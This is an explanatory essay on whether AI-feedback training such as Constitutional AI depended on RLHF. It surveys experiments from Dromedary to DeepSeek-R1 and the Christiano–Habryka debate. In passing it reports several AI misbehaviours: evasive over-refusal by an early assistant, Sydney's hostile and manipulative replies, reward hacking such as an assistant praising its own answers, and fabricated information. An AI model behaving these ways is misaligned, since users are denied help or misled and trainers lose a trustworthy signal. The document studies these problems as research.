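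Christiano also argues that researchers must build the basic solution before they can study how it fails. They can predict failures on paper, but they learn more from a working system, and other people take a problem more seriously once they have seen it. Anthropic's experience with evasive answers fits this well. Its helpful-and-harmless assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could get stuck giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

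They designed Constitutional AI partly to fix this. They wanted an assistant that would still refuse to help with unethical requests but would always engage with the person and explain its objection. Two other aims also came from their experience with RLHF. They wanted to write the goals down as principles, because nobody can read tens of thousands of human labels and summarise what a model will learn from them. They also wanted to change those goals without collecting new labels each time. A team that had never run RLHF would have had less reason to want any of these things.

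Christiano's third reason is that building systems creates expertise, some of which comes from mistakes that are hard to anticipate. During the 2019 experiments, a change to the code reversed the sign of both the reward and the drift penalty. Because the penalty was reversed too, the model kept writing fluent text while it learned to do the opposite of what the labelers wanted. The labelers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving labelers a way to halt a training run, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to stop an assembly line.

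Researchers also needed a reason to trust an AI labeler, and human comparisons gave them one. Stiennon and colleagues had shown how to interpret a model's agreement with people. On news summaries, their 6.7-billion-parameter preference model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, which was close to the best result one could expect because two labelers agreed with each other only 66.9% of the time. Further tests against people exposed a bias toward longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, the preference model chose the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people.

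Bai and colleagues checked language models as judges in the same way, and said the result motivated their use of AI feedback. Without RLHF, they would have had no preference model trained on human feedback to compare against.

Finally, for several years people may have been the only usable source of feedback. Lambert writes that when researchers first trained models successfully with RLHF, human data was "the only viable way" to improve them like this. He dates reliable AI judges to models of GPT-4's class, the first of which appeared in 2023. Ziegler and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2019, writing that "if we want RL fine-tuning we need human data too." The main alternative they considered was an automatic formula, such as counting the words a summary shares with a reference text. Earlier research had found that training on such formulas could make the writing worse. A defender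 of RLHF can add that GPT-4 was itself trained with RLHF, so RLHF helped produce the first reliable AI judges.

### Which parts depended on human feedback

RLHF came first and Anthropic reused it, but that doesn't show that AI feedback needed RLHF, because laboratories naturally build on the tools they already have. A better test is whether each reused part needs people to compare a model's responses.

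| Reused part | Earlier project | Does it need human comparisons of a model's responses? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model trained on comparisons | Robots and games, 2017 | No, it also worked with computed labels |
| PPO | Language models, 2019 | No, it is a general-purpose algorithm |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | Language models, 2019 | No, earlier researchers had used it without them |
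| Prompted and distilled assistant | Anthropic, 2021 | No, researchers wrote the conversations |
| Preliminary training of preference models | Anthropic, 2021 | No, it used public votes and edits |
| Test conversations for the labeler | Anthropic, 2021 | Yes, but only for testing |
| Helpful-only model | Anthropic, 2022 | Yes |
| Helpfulness comparisons | Anthropic, 2022 | Yes |

The preference model is the most important entry, and the 2017 study contains good evidence that it doesn't depend on people. Christiano and colleagues also collected labels from a program that chose whichever clip had the higher true score. Human labels were usually somewhat less effective than these synthetic ones, and in some robotics tasks only half as efficient. The researchers used synthetic labels for all their tests of which parts of the method mattered, so they discovered the endless Pong rallies, and the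 need to keep collecting comparisons during training, without human feedback.

The program could judge only tasks that already had a score, so people had to judge the backflip. These experiments show that the training method works with any consistent labeler, but not that a suitable non-human labeler existed in 2017 for tasks people cared about.

The drift penalty has a similar history. Ziegler and colleagues took it from work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who trained models in 2017 with rewards based on music theory and only later turned to human preferences in conversation.

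Ziegler and colleagues also used a method close to RLAIF three years before it had a name. They trained a small classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and had it choose between continuations in place of a human labeler. They trained a preference model on these choices, then used it to train a language model. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, this worked nearly as well as using the classifier's scores directly. The classifier's training data contained people's opinions of products, but no human comparisons of a model's responses.

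In 77% of comparisons, people preferred text from a model trained on 5,000 human choices to text from one trained with the classifier. This supports the view that human labels were better in 2019, though the test favoured them. The judges followed the same instructions as the labelers whose choices trained the preferred model, while the classifier had learned from product reviews and had to judge passages from books. The result is weak evidence about feedback from a large language model that can read instructions.

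Some features of RLHF exist because the labelers are human. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because people found it hard to give consistent scores. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted preference for a clip can never exceed 95%. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 and gave them up, partly because the labelers' standards drifted as the model changed. A fixed AI labeler's standards don't drift as the writing improves, and Google's direct RLAIF went back to ratings from 1 to 10. But comparisons have some value whoever makes them. On Christiano and colleagues' robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than scores even with synthetic labels, because the size of the rewards varied so much.

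The argument from expensive overseers is weaker for AI feedback. RLHF needed a preference model, the ingredient Christiano stresses most, because people can't judge millions of responses. A language model can, so AI feedback doesn't require a preference model, and direct RLAIF doesn't use one. A preference model may still save money, because running a large labeler millions of times takes a lot of computing.

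The problems that researchers found along the way also fall into two groups. Some, such as copied summaries and evasive answers, came from the habits of particular labelers. These faults made people want a different kind of labeler, but a team that had started with AI labels would not have had them to correct. It would have met others, such as the preachy answers that Anthropic had to edit its principles to reduce. Over-optimisation belongs to the second group. It affects any imperfect score, so researchers could have learned about it from AI feedback too. Stiennon and colleagues found that it happened sooner, and at a lower level of quality, when they used a word-overlap formula instead of a preference model.

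Validating an AI labeler requires human judgments but not RLHF. Anthropic's researchers wrote and judged the conversations used to test its labeler, and they had about half of them before the company built its helpful-and-harmless assistant. A few hundred judgments are enough to measure how often a labeler agrees with people, whereas RLHF typically uses tens of thousands for training. Bai and colleagues could claim that their method equaled or exceeded human feedback only because they had models trained on human feedback for comparison, but the accuracy of the AI labels didn't come from those models.

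The argument about timing is harder to answer, because language models in 2017 and 2019 were too weak to judge open-ended answers. But AI feedback needed better language models, which came mainly from larger-scale pretraining. RLHF could start earlier because people were already capable judges. That would explain the order of events even if neither method had contributed to the other. Constitutional AI's main runs used a base model as the judge, so at least for harmlessness, a capable labeler did not have to come from RLHF. Anthropic still relied on people to judge helpfulness, which fits Lambert's view that dependable general-purpose judges came later.

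The order was also partly a choice. Before the 2017 project began, Christiano considered using only algorithmic feedback, to show that a practical number of labels was enough. Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. This made sense because a 2012 study of the same general approach had used simulated preferences, and Christiano and colleagues noted that it wasn't clear whether its methods would work with real people. That doubt would have mattered much less to someone who wanted to train on AI labels. An algorithmic project could have produced the preference model and much of the software without any human comparisons, though training on AI labels would still have had to wait for a language model good enough to act as the judge.

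## The case that another route was open

Constitutional AI still relied on human comparisons for helpfulness, but Bai and colleagues expected that a developer could get a helpful assistant that follows instructions without human feedback, "starting from only a pretrained LM and extensive prompting".

In "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", Bai et al. saw nothing in the procedure that limited it to reducing harm. They expected the same methods to change a model's writing style, tone or personality, and to produce labels for dozens of behaviours. Helpfulness would be another such behaviour, labelled using a principle that favours the more helpful response.

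The prediction carries some weight because the researchers had run both methods. But they also had a new method to recommend, and they left the experiment to others. The prediction is also narrower than it may sound, because they wrote that they did not want to remove human supervision entirely and thought a few very good human demonstrations of critique and judgment would improve the results.

Some participants in online discussions of AI alignment go further and treat most details of Constitutional AI as accidents of how Anthropic happened to work. They see the method as a way to automate the creation of training data used after pretraining, with one recipe for example responses and another for preferences. Only the constitution has to come from outside. Any capable model, they argue, could follow the first recipe, and the preferences from the second could be used in DPO as easily as in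 reinforcement learning. With DPO, the name RLAIF would no longer fit.

This seems accurate as a description of the design. But model-generated data is useful only if the model is good enough, so the argument depends on what models without RLHF could do at the time.

### The route step by step

Suppose a developer in 2022 has a large base model, a set of written requests and no human comparisons of responses. The developer puts a few sample conversations with a helpful assistant before each request, and the base model continues in the assistant's style. If the request is about getting red wine out of a wool carpet, the model might recommend bleach and then invent a second question from the user.

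The developer then shows the model some worked examples of criticism and asks it to criticise its answer against a written principle, such as whether the advice suits the user's situation. The model replies that bleach damages wool and that the second question doesn't belong in the answer. When asked for a revision, it recommends cold water and a mild detergent, then stops. The developer repeats this for many thousands of requests and fine-tunes the base model on the revised answers alone. This produces an instruction-tuned model that no longer needs the sample conversations.

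This new model writes two answers to each request in a new set. It also acts as the labeler, choosing the better answer under one principle about helpfulness or harm. The developer then either trains a preference model on the choices and runs reinforcement learning, or applies DPO, which became available in 2023. People have written the requests, principles and examples, but no person has compared two answers.

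Researchers had published most of the parts by the end of 2022, though not always with a model that had avoided RLHF.

| Step | Early example | Size of model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a base model to act as an assistant | Anthropic, 2021 | Up to 52 billion parameters |
| Training the prompt's effect into the model (context distillation) | Anthropic, 2021 | Up to 52 billion |
| Supervised fine-tuning on instructions | OpenAI, 2022, and other groups at about the same time | 1.3 to 175 billion |
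| Critique and revision under written principles | Anthropic, 2022 | Up to 52 billion, using an RLHF model |
| Choosing the less harmful of two responses | Anthropic, 2022 | 52 billion, using a base model |
| Preference model and policy-gradient reinforcement learning | OpenAI, 2019 | 774 million |

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, worked on much smaller models than the other steps did. The steps that need judgment determine how large the model must be, since Anthropic's smaller models labeled less accurately and were worse at revising without a critique. The route therefore seems to have opened in about 2022, for models with tens of billions of parameters. That is too late to show that anyone could have skipped RLHF in 2017 or 2019, but Anthropic could have tried this route instead of starting from an RLHF model.

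The other route might not have worked as well. The base model was generally worse than the helpful-only model at step-by-step reasoning, so its critiques might have been worse too. Nobody at Anthropic had shown that a base model's labels for helpfulness were good enough to train on.

Anthropic had also stopped using context distillation as a first stage before RLHF, because the gain from reinforcement learning was much larger. This suggests that prompting and imitation alone would have produced a much weaker assistant than RLHF did. But the reinforcement learning in that comparison used human labels, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain AI labels could have produced. Several groups later tried to build assistants by this route.

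### Would good dialogues have been enough?

Others have argued that developers could have turned a base model into a useful chatbot with supervised fine-tuning alone. Fine-tuning on instructions was an obvious commercial step, and OpenAI sold access to instruction-tuned models before ChatGPT. In his 2023 defence of RLHF research, Christiano similarly wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now" and that imitation worked nearly as well.

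Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that he was very confused by this. ChatGPT had just become a huge success, and he thought RLHF was roughly the only thing separating it from GPT-3. The two men were arguing about whether RLHF had done harm. Habryka believed ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, so the more RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT, the more responsibility RLHF's inventors bore. Christiano's low estimate of its importance was therefore convenient for him, though he had evidence for it.

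Christiano's main evidence was a pair of OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, trained with supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Direct comparisons he had seen suggested a real but modest difference between them. He attributed ChatGPT's success more to its training for conversation, its ease of access, and large improvements in the underlying models since GPT-3 that the public hadn't noticed than to RLHF. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

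This comparison supports the case against RLHF less than it appears to. The supervised model learned from examples that people had written or rated highly, so human judgments had selected part of its training data. The comparison therefore shows what reinforcement learning added, but not what a developer could do without people judging responses.

Habryka answered that RLHF could train for a wider range of goals. He thought good dialogues would have been much more painful to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over details such as keeping the model away from controversial statements. He considered such statements the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that OpenAI had almost certainly written supervised examples too, and that examples specify behaviour more precisely than comparisons do. He agreed that supervised fine-tuning gave worse results, but blamed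 the failures of earlier chatbots on much weaker underlying models.

Other participants mostly offered impressions. One had run small Turing tests with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another thought that imitation and clever prompting would have impressed a journalist or an investor just as much. A third guessed that the two methods differ little in producing good responses and more in preventing bad ones, which matters a lot when a company decides whether to release a product.

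That guess is worth taking seriously because supervised fine-tuning, unlike preference training, never penalises bad responses that the model itself generates. It only makes the example responses more likely. This favours Habryka on the value of good dialogues, but it is a reason to use preference training, not human labels. The route described above also ends in preference training, with a model choosing which responses to penalise.

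The two also argued about the size of ChatGPT's effect. Habryka compared it to $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano called this unreasonable, but accepted an increase of 2–5% once he learned that Habryka was counting total investment of $200–500 billion a year. Christiano guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka guessed closer to eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, but neither had a way to measure its share.

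### Was RLHF bound to be invented?

Christiano said he had never doubted that someone would eventually develop RLHF. He argued that John Schulman, whose team had built ChatGPT and who specialised in reinforcement learning, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without Christiano. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided the work if someone had argued strongly that it would speed up commercial AI. He wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano's circle had not influenced. He said Anthropic did not count because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

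DeepMind is a partial exception. It built Sparrow, a 2022 assistant that Bai and colleagues list among the systems trained on human data. But one of Sparrow's authors, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's first team for RLHF on language models before he moved to DeepMind, so the overlap of staff was even wider than Habryka described. Because of this overlap, nobody can point to an independent invention of RLHF. This is weak evidence that others couldn't have invented it, however, because OpenAI and DeepMind had published the method in 2017 and no laboratory needed to discover it again after that.

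Christiano defends his work on RLHF only for its timing. He thinks others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important, and that his work made this happen sooner. His defence therefore doesn't require the work to have been indispensable. He also wanted to steer the field towards a clean method with an adjustable reward, and away from improvised fixes that might have worked about as well.

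In his replies, he makes two separate claims about whether RLHF was replaceable. The first is that other people would have invented it, in which case it might still have come before AI feedback. The second is that imitation or improvised alternatives would have worked nearly as well, and only this claim weakens the case that RLHF was necessary. He thought that if nobody had adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that such alternatives worked just as well.

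Christiano, one of RLHF's main developers, also mentioned a possibility close to AI feedback. He said that if developers had waited, their models might have become good enough to predict human judgments without any special training, and the developers could have used those predictions instead of collecting new data. He said his group had discussed this at the time.

He had expected methods such as debate to start working with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, but later said he had been too optimistic by about two orders of magnitude. He found this the most compelling argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have waited until the later methods were practical.

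### The dispute over Sydney

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, internally named Sydney, launched in February 2023 and soon became notorious for hostile and manipulative replies. Habryka treated the chatbot as a test of the next best technique after RLHF. He called the result "economically unviable" and predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

But his example relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained the model. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had suggested that Sydney was an early GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, without access to OpenAI's RLHF data. The software developer Willison shared the idea in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT*, as speculation that fitted some of his suspicions.

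Some later evidence supported it. Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot used an early version of GPT-4, and the head of its responsible-AI engineering team described fine-tuning and filtering at length without mentioning RLHF. OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching too soon, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*. But a later magazine account, based largely on Microsoft sources, does mention RLHF. Branwen doubts that account, and Microsoft has not published the training details that would settle the question.

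Even if he was right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several other ways. It read live search results, which soon included articles about its own strange behaviour. A Microsoft manager said that in long conversations it lost track of who had said what and began to continue the user's side of an argument. It also repeated itself a lot. One participant in the exchange blamed poor supervised training, pointing out that text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA didn't have this fault, although neither had been through RLHF. Habryka found that plausible but remained sceptical, and offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to repair it with more supervised training alone.

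Branwen made a better point for Habryka's side. Benchmarks of ordinary tasks measure average performance, and two models with similar averages can behave very differently when thousands of users try to break them. The modest difference between OpenAI's two models may therefore understate what RLHF was worth to a company with a reputation to protect. But Sydney provides little evidence about the alternative route because, if Branwen's account is correct, Microsoft did no preference training with either human or AI labels.

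### Reinforcement learning without a preference model

A later experiment showed that reinforcement learning on a base model can work on a large scale without anyone's preferences. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They used a short template to tell the model to write its reasoning before its answer.

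A program supplied the reward. It compared mathematical answers with the known solution, ran code against test cases, and gave a separate reward for keeping to the template. The researchers avoided preference models for these tasks because they had found that large-scale training leads to reward hacking. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) compared their rewards. The training signal for answer $i$ is

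$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and std is the standard deviation. Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, the others earn 0, and all keep to the template. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a signal of about $+1.73$ and each wrong one about $-0.58$. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward and the question teaches the model nothing.

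The model generated more than five million answers over 10,400 training steps. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score. It also learned to write longer solutions and recheck its work.

Other groups got similar results. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) describes a simpler version in which a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. With a suitable prompt, even an untrained base model usually followed the required format, so the method needed no separate reward for formatting. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports large gains across a range of base models. It also reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning beforehand can hold back advanced reasoning. Some of the improvement may come from abilities the base model already had. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites a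 finding that, for some models, random or incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones.

These experiments show that large-scale reinforcement learning can improve a base model that hasn't first become an assistant, which removes one possible reason for thinking AI feedback needs RLHF. But they rely on questions whose answers a program can check. A letter of condolence has no reference answer, and neither does advice on whether to leave a job. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains that people's preferences about text are subjective and make a less reliable reward than a verifiable answer in mathematics or code.

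DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, was often hard to read, and did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added thousands of conversational examples, more supervised fine-tuning and two reward models. One learned to recognise unsafe responses from 106,000 prompts with labeled answers. The other learned helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear difference in score.

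For open-ended behaviour, then, DeepSeek went back to a preference model but took the helpfulness labels from an AI. This resembles the last part of the alternative route, except that the labeler was a finished assistant whose own training had used preference pairs. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who thinks R1 may have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models. But R1's success shows what was possible with a base model from the end of 2024, which was probably much more capable than the one Anthropic had in 2022. Even with that model, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led to reward hacking.

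## Attempts to build AI-feedback training from a base model

In separate experiments, models without RLHF have written the training answers, critiques and preference labels, but most of these experiments used an RLHF model or human comparisons at another step. Researchers usually name only the trained model in their summaries, so readers have to look further to learn which models wrote and judged the answers.

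### Dromedary

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, built an assistant called Dromedary from Meta's base model LLaMA-65b. They wanted to do this without relying on a finished assistant. Two popular open models of the time, Alpaca and Vicuna, had learned by imitating OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, and Sun and colleagues pointed out that such models indirectly depend on the human supervision behind the assistants they copy.

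"Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision" reports a four-stage method for which people supplied fewer than 300 lines of text, made up of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 worked examples.

In the first stage, the base model wrote 267,597 prompts in the style of examples drawn from 175 existing tasks. Another 20 seed prompts described types of question that a language model can't answer reliably, such as questions about future events or ones needing legal expertise. The model proposed topics for each type and then wrote questions about them, adding 99,121 prompts.

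In the second stage, the base model answered the prompts. The researchers put the principles and worked examples, about 1,800 tokens in all, before each prompt. Every example showed the assistant choosing the relevant principles in its "internal thoughts" before replying. In one, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. In its thoughts, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and chooses the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. It then explains this limit to the user and names Joe Biden as president at the cutoff. After removing low-quality responses, the researchers had 258,878 prompts with answers.

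In the third stage, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on these prompts and answers, leaving out the principles, examples and thoughts. This is much like Anthropic's context distillation, and the new model did better on the benchmarks than the base model did with the full prompt. But its answers were often too short, and it sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage without addressing the question. So in the last stage, the researchers prompted this model to write at length, collected 358,777 longer answers, and fine-tuned LLaMA-65b again on those.

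The table gives results from two tests. In the first, models choose the better of two responses in about 200 cases covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In the second, TruthfulQA, they write answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. A dash means Sun and colleagues gave no figure.

| Model | Training after the base model | Better response chosen | Answers both true and informative |
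|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65b | None | 77% | 53% |
| Alpaca-65b | Imitated text-davinci-003 | 79% | 47% |
| Dromedary, before the last stage | Its own answers | 85% | 57% |
| Dromedary, final | Its own longer answers | 83% | 61% |
| text-davinci-003 | SFT and RLHF | – | 59% |
| ChatGPT | SFT and RLHF | 87% | – |
| Vicuna-13b | Imitated ChatGPT | – | 84% |

ChatGPT beat the final Dromedary by about eight questions on the first test. Most of Dromedary's gain over LLaMA was in harmlessness, where the score rose from 71% to 91%. The base model could already recognise helpful answers fairly well, scoring 83% on helpfulness to Dromedary's 85%.

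Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the chatbots' answers to a set of open-ended questions. Dromedary did better than Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but worse than ChatGPT and Vicuna. It was relatively strong on mathematics and coding, and weak on role-play and writing, where the organisation of an answer matters more. The researchers ran no human evaluation, and found that Dromedary sometimes violated its own principles by making up information.

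Dromedary made almost no direct use of RLHF models, since none of them wrote its answers. The main exception is 910 short question-and-answer pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that taught the model to identify itself. They made up less than 0.4% of the fine-tuning data, though they aren't included in the count of 300 lines.

RLHF probably also influenced Dromedary through the people who designed it. They drew on Constitutional AI and Microsoft's Bing chatbot when they wrote the principles, and they most likely had ChatGPT in mind when they wrote the reply in the worked example. That reply begins "As an AI language model", a typical ChatGPT phrase at the time, and gives ChatGPT's cutoff, September 2021, as the limit of the assistant's knowledge. Dromedary's replies to harmful requests also begin "As an AI language model", so a few pages of text were enough to pass on the manner of an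 RLHF assistant without any of its data.

Dromedary is only a partial test of the alternative route, because it learned from AI-written demonstrations rather than from AI feedback as defined here. No model criticised or compared its answers. Sun and colleagues wrote that Constitutional AI's self-critique "necessitates RLHF warm-up", but they offered no experiment to support this. Bai and colleagues had thought that any model trained to follow instructions would be enough.

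### SALMON: adding a preference model

The same group added AI feedback in *SALMON* (2023), which describes Dromedary-2, built from the LLaMA-2-70b base model. The supervised stage was much as before, with six worked examples and an improved prompt. LLaMA-2 accepted longer prompts, so the examples could be fuller. Sun and colleagues reported that Dromedary-2 did better than the original Dromedary even without the separate stage for longer answers.

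SALMON's main innovation was a preference model that takes a list of principles as input. An ordinary preference model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ the score $r(x,y)$, while SALMON's gives it the score $r(x,y,c)$, where $c$ is the list of principles. For example, if one answer about boiling an egg is a single sentence and another fills a page, the short one should score higher under a principle favoring brevity and lower under one favoring detail.

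The supervised version of Dromedary-2 produced the preference model's training data by comparing pairs of its own responses under one principle at a time. Each training example listed several principles, some of them reversed, and its label followed the principle that separated the two responses most clearly. The researchers could therefore change the assistant's behaviour during reinforcement learning by editing the list. They did this to counter reward hacking, for example when the assistant began to praise its own answers.

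Dromedary-2 scored about 7.4 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten. LLaMA-2-Chat-70b, Meta's assistant, scored 6.9. Both assistants came from the same base model, but Meta had trained its version with RLHF on more than a million human comparisons.

But Dromedary-2 also used human comparisons. Before training the preference model on AI labels, the researchers trained it on public preference data so that it would generalise better and resist reward hacking. This data included about 160,000 of the human comparisons that Anthropic had released from its 2022 RLHF project. The researchers limit Dromedary-2's human demonstrations to the six examples, and they describe its behaviour during reinforcement learning as "fully controlled by human-defined principles". Dromedary-2 is good evidence that a model without RLHF can label its own responses usefully, but we can't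 tell from its score how well those labels would have worked alone.

### Following principles without any labels

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAMI, an algorithm that needs no labeler. SAMI uses a set of requests and several constitutions to train a base model so that its responses depend more strongly on which constitution it is given.

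For a request $x$, the researchers pick $N$ constitutions $c_1, \dots, c_N$, and the model writes a response $y_i$ under each. They then calculate how likely each response would have been under every constitution. The loss for response $i$ includes the term

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, c_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, c_j)}$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, c_j)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y_i$ after reading constitution $c_j$. The term is small when the response is much more likely under its own constitution than under the others.

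With two constitutions, a response equally likely under both adds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss. If it is four times as likely under its own constitution, the fraction is 0.8 and the term falls to 0.22. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with two constitutions in place of two responses. The "correct" constitution is always the one used to generate the response, so nobody has to decide which response is better.

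The loss also doesn't favour good behaviour over bad. A rude answer written under a constitution that requires rudeness scores as well as a polite answer written under one that requires politeness. SAMI makes the model follow principles more closely, and the developer chooses the principles.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, Mistral's base model Mistral-7B, after training with SAMI, beat the untrained version 66–77% of the time on dialogue and summarisation. On dialogue, it also beat Mistral's own instruction-tuned version 55–57% of the time. Claude Opus, a finished Anthropic assistant, had written the principles used in training. Fränken and colleagues then trained a larger base model, Mixtral-8x7B, on principles written by a weaker model, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Mixtral reached a 65% win rate on summarisation, so principles from an RLHF model weren't essential.

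A follow-up, *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), had more trouble with the base model. The original plan was for Llama-3.1-8B-Base to write its own training data, but the final experiment used data from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant that Meta had trained with human preference data. Judging by a constitution, GPT-4 preferred the SAMI model to an SFT model 58.15% of the time and to a DPO model 57.50% of the time. It preferred the DPO model to the SFT model 56.50% of the time. All three models learned from the Instruct model's writing, so these figures compare training methods and don't show whether a base model could have supplied the data.

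Fränken and colleagues also mention earlier research in which a base model, given only a system prompt with behavioural principles and some stylistic examples, matched the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B and the RLHF-trained LLaMA-2-70b-chat. They note that such prompts still need carefully chosen examples and don't teach a model to follow new principles in general. Still, the finding suggests that much of an assistant's apparent skill is already present in the base model.

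### Models that judge their own responses

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University had one model both answer requests and grade the answers. They started from the base model Llama 2 70B and used two sets of seed data from Open Assistant, a public collection in which volunteers had written and ranked replies. One set contained 3,200 of the top-ranked replies. The other contained 1,630 examples of a model grading replies, chosen because its scores agreed with the volunteers' rankings.

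After fine-tuning on both sets, the model wrote several answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for DPO, then repeated the cycle with the improved model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, the model's win rate rose from 9.9% after fine-tuning to 15.4% after one round of DPO and 20.4% after two.

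Almost all the feedback came from the model itself, but it had learned to grade from examples selected using human rankings. A more minor dependence is that Llama 2-Chat, which was trained with RLHF, generated the new prompts in the main experiments. The experiment shows that a small amount of human preference data can support training that relies mostly on AI feedback, but leaves open whether the training would have worked without that data.

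Smaller models may struggle with this kind of self-improvement. In *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), Xue Zhang repeated the Constitutional AI procedure with Llama 3-8B, using DPO for the preference stage. The rate of successful attacks fell by 40.8%, but the helpfulness score fell by 9.8%, and the final model showed clear signs of *model collapse*, a decline in quality that can occur when a model trains on its own output. Zhang suggested that the small model's writing was too poor to learn from, and that self-improvement may appear only in larger models. One small replication can't establish this, but the explanation fits Bai and colleagues' results with small models.

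### Labels from a base model's own consistency

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went furthest in removing people from the labeling. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, gives the model no principles and no correct examples. It looks for a set of labels that the model finds predictable and that don't contradict one another. The score for a labeled dataset $D$ is

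$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i, y_i)\}\big) - I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, such as whether response A is better than response B, and $y_i$ is its label. $P_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns to that label given all the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labels that put A above B in one place and B above A in another, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

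The search begins with a few random labels. It adds or changes one label at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the score improves. If the model has a firm concept of helpfulness, labels that fit this concept, unlike random labels, will predict one another well.

On preference data from Alpaca, training on these labels worked better than training on crowdworkers' labels. On TruthfulQA and on checking solutions to school mathematics problems, it matched training on the correct labels. The first version of the study, published in June 2025, also describes a preference model that Wen and colleagues built without human labels and used to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both the preference model and the assistant did better than counterparts trained with human labels.

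Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that preference training for general assistance can work without human comparisons. But the method can only find distinctions that are already prominent in the model. It did no better than chance when the researchers wanted labels that favoured poems mentioning the sun, an arbitrary preference. It works for helpfulness because the base model already contains a clear concept of helpfulness, which raises the question of where that concept came from.

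### A base Mistral-7B with a borrowed labeler

In *Beyond Preferences*, a January 2026 study from Duke University, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues report aligning a pretrained Mistral-7B using critique, revision and AI preferences. Other models wrote the critiques and chose between the responses, so the study is not a clear case of Constitutional AI from a base model alone.

For the supervised stage, Mistral-Instruct v0.1, Mistral's instruction-tuned version of the same model, answered 2,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. It then criticised each answer under a randomly chosen principle and revised it. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on the revisions. For the preference stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini chose the one that better fitted a randomly chosen principle. It failed to choose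 in about 25 cases per constitution, which left just under 4,000 pairs for DPO.

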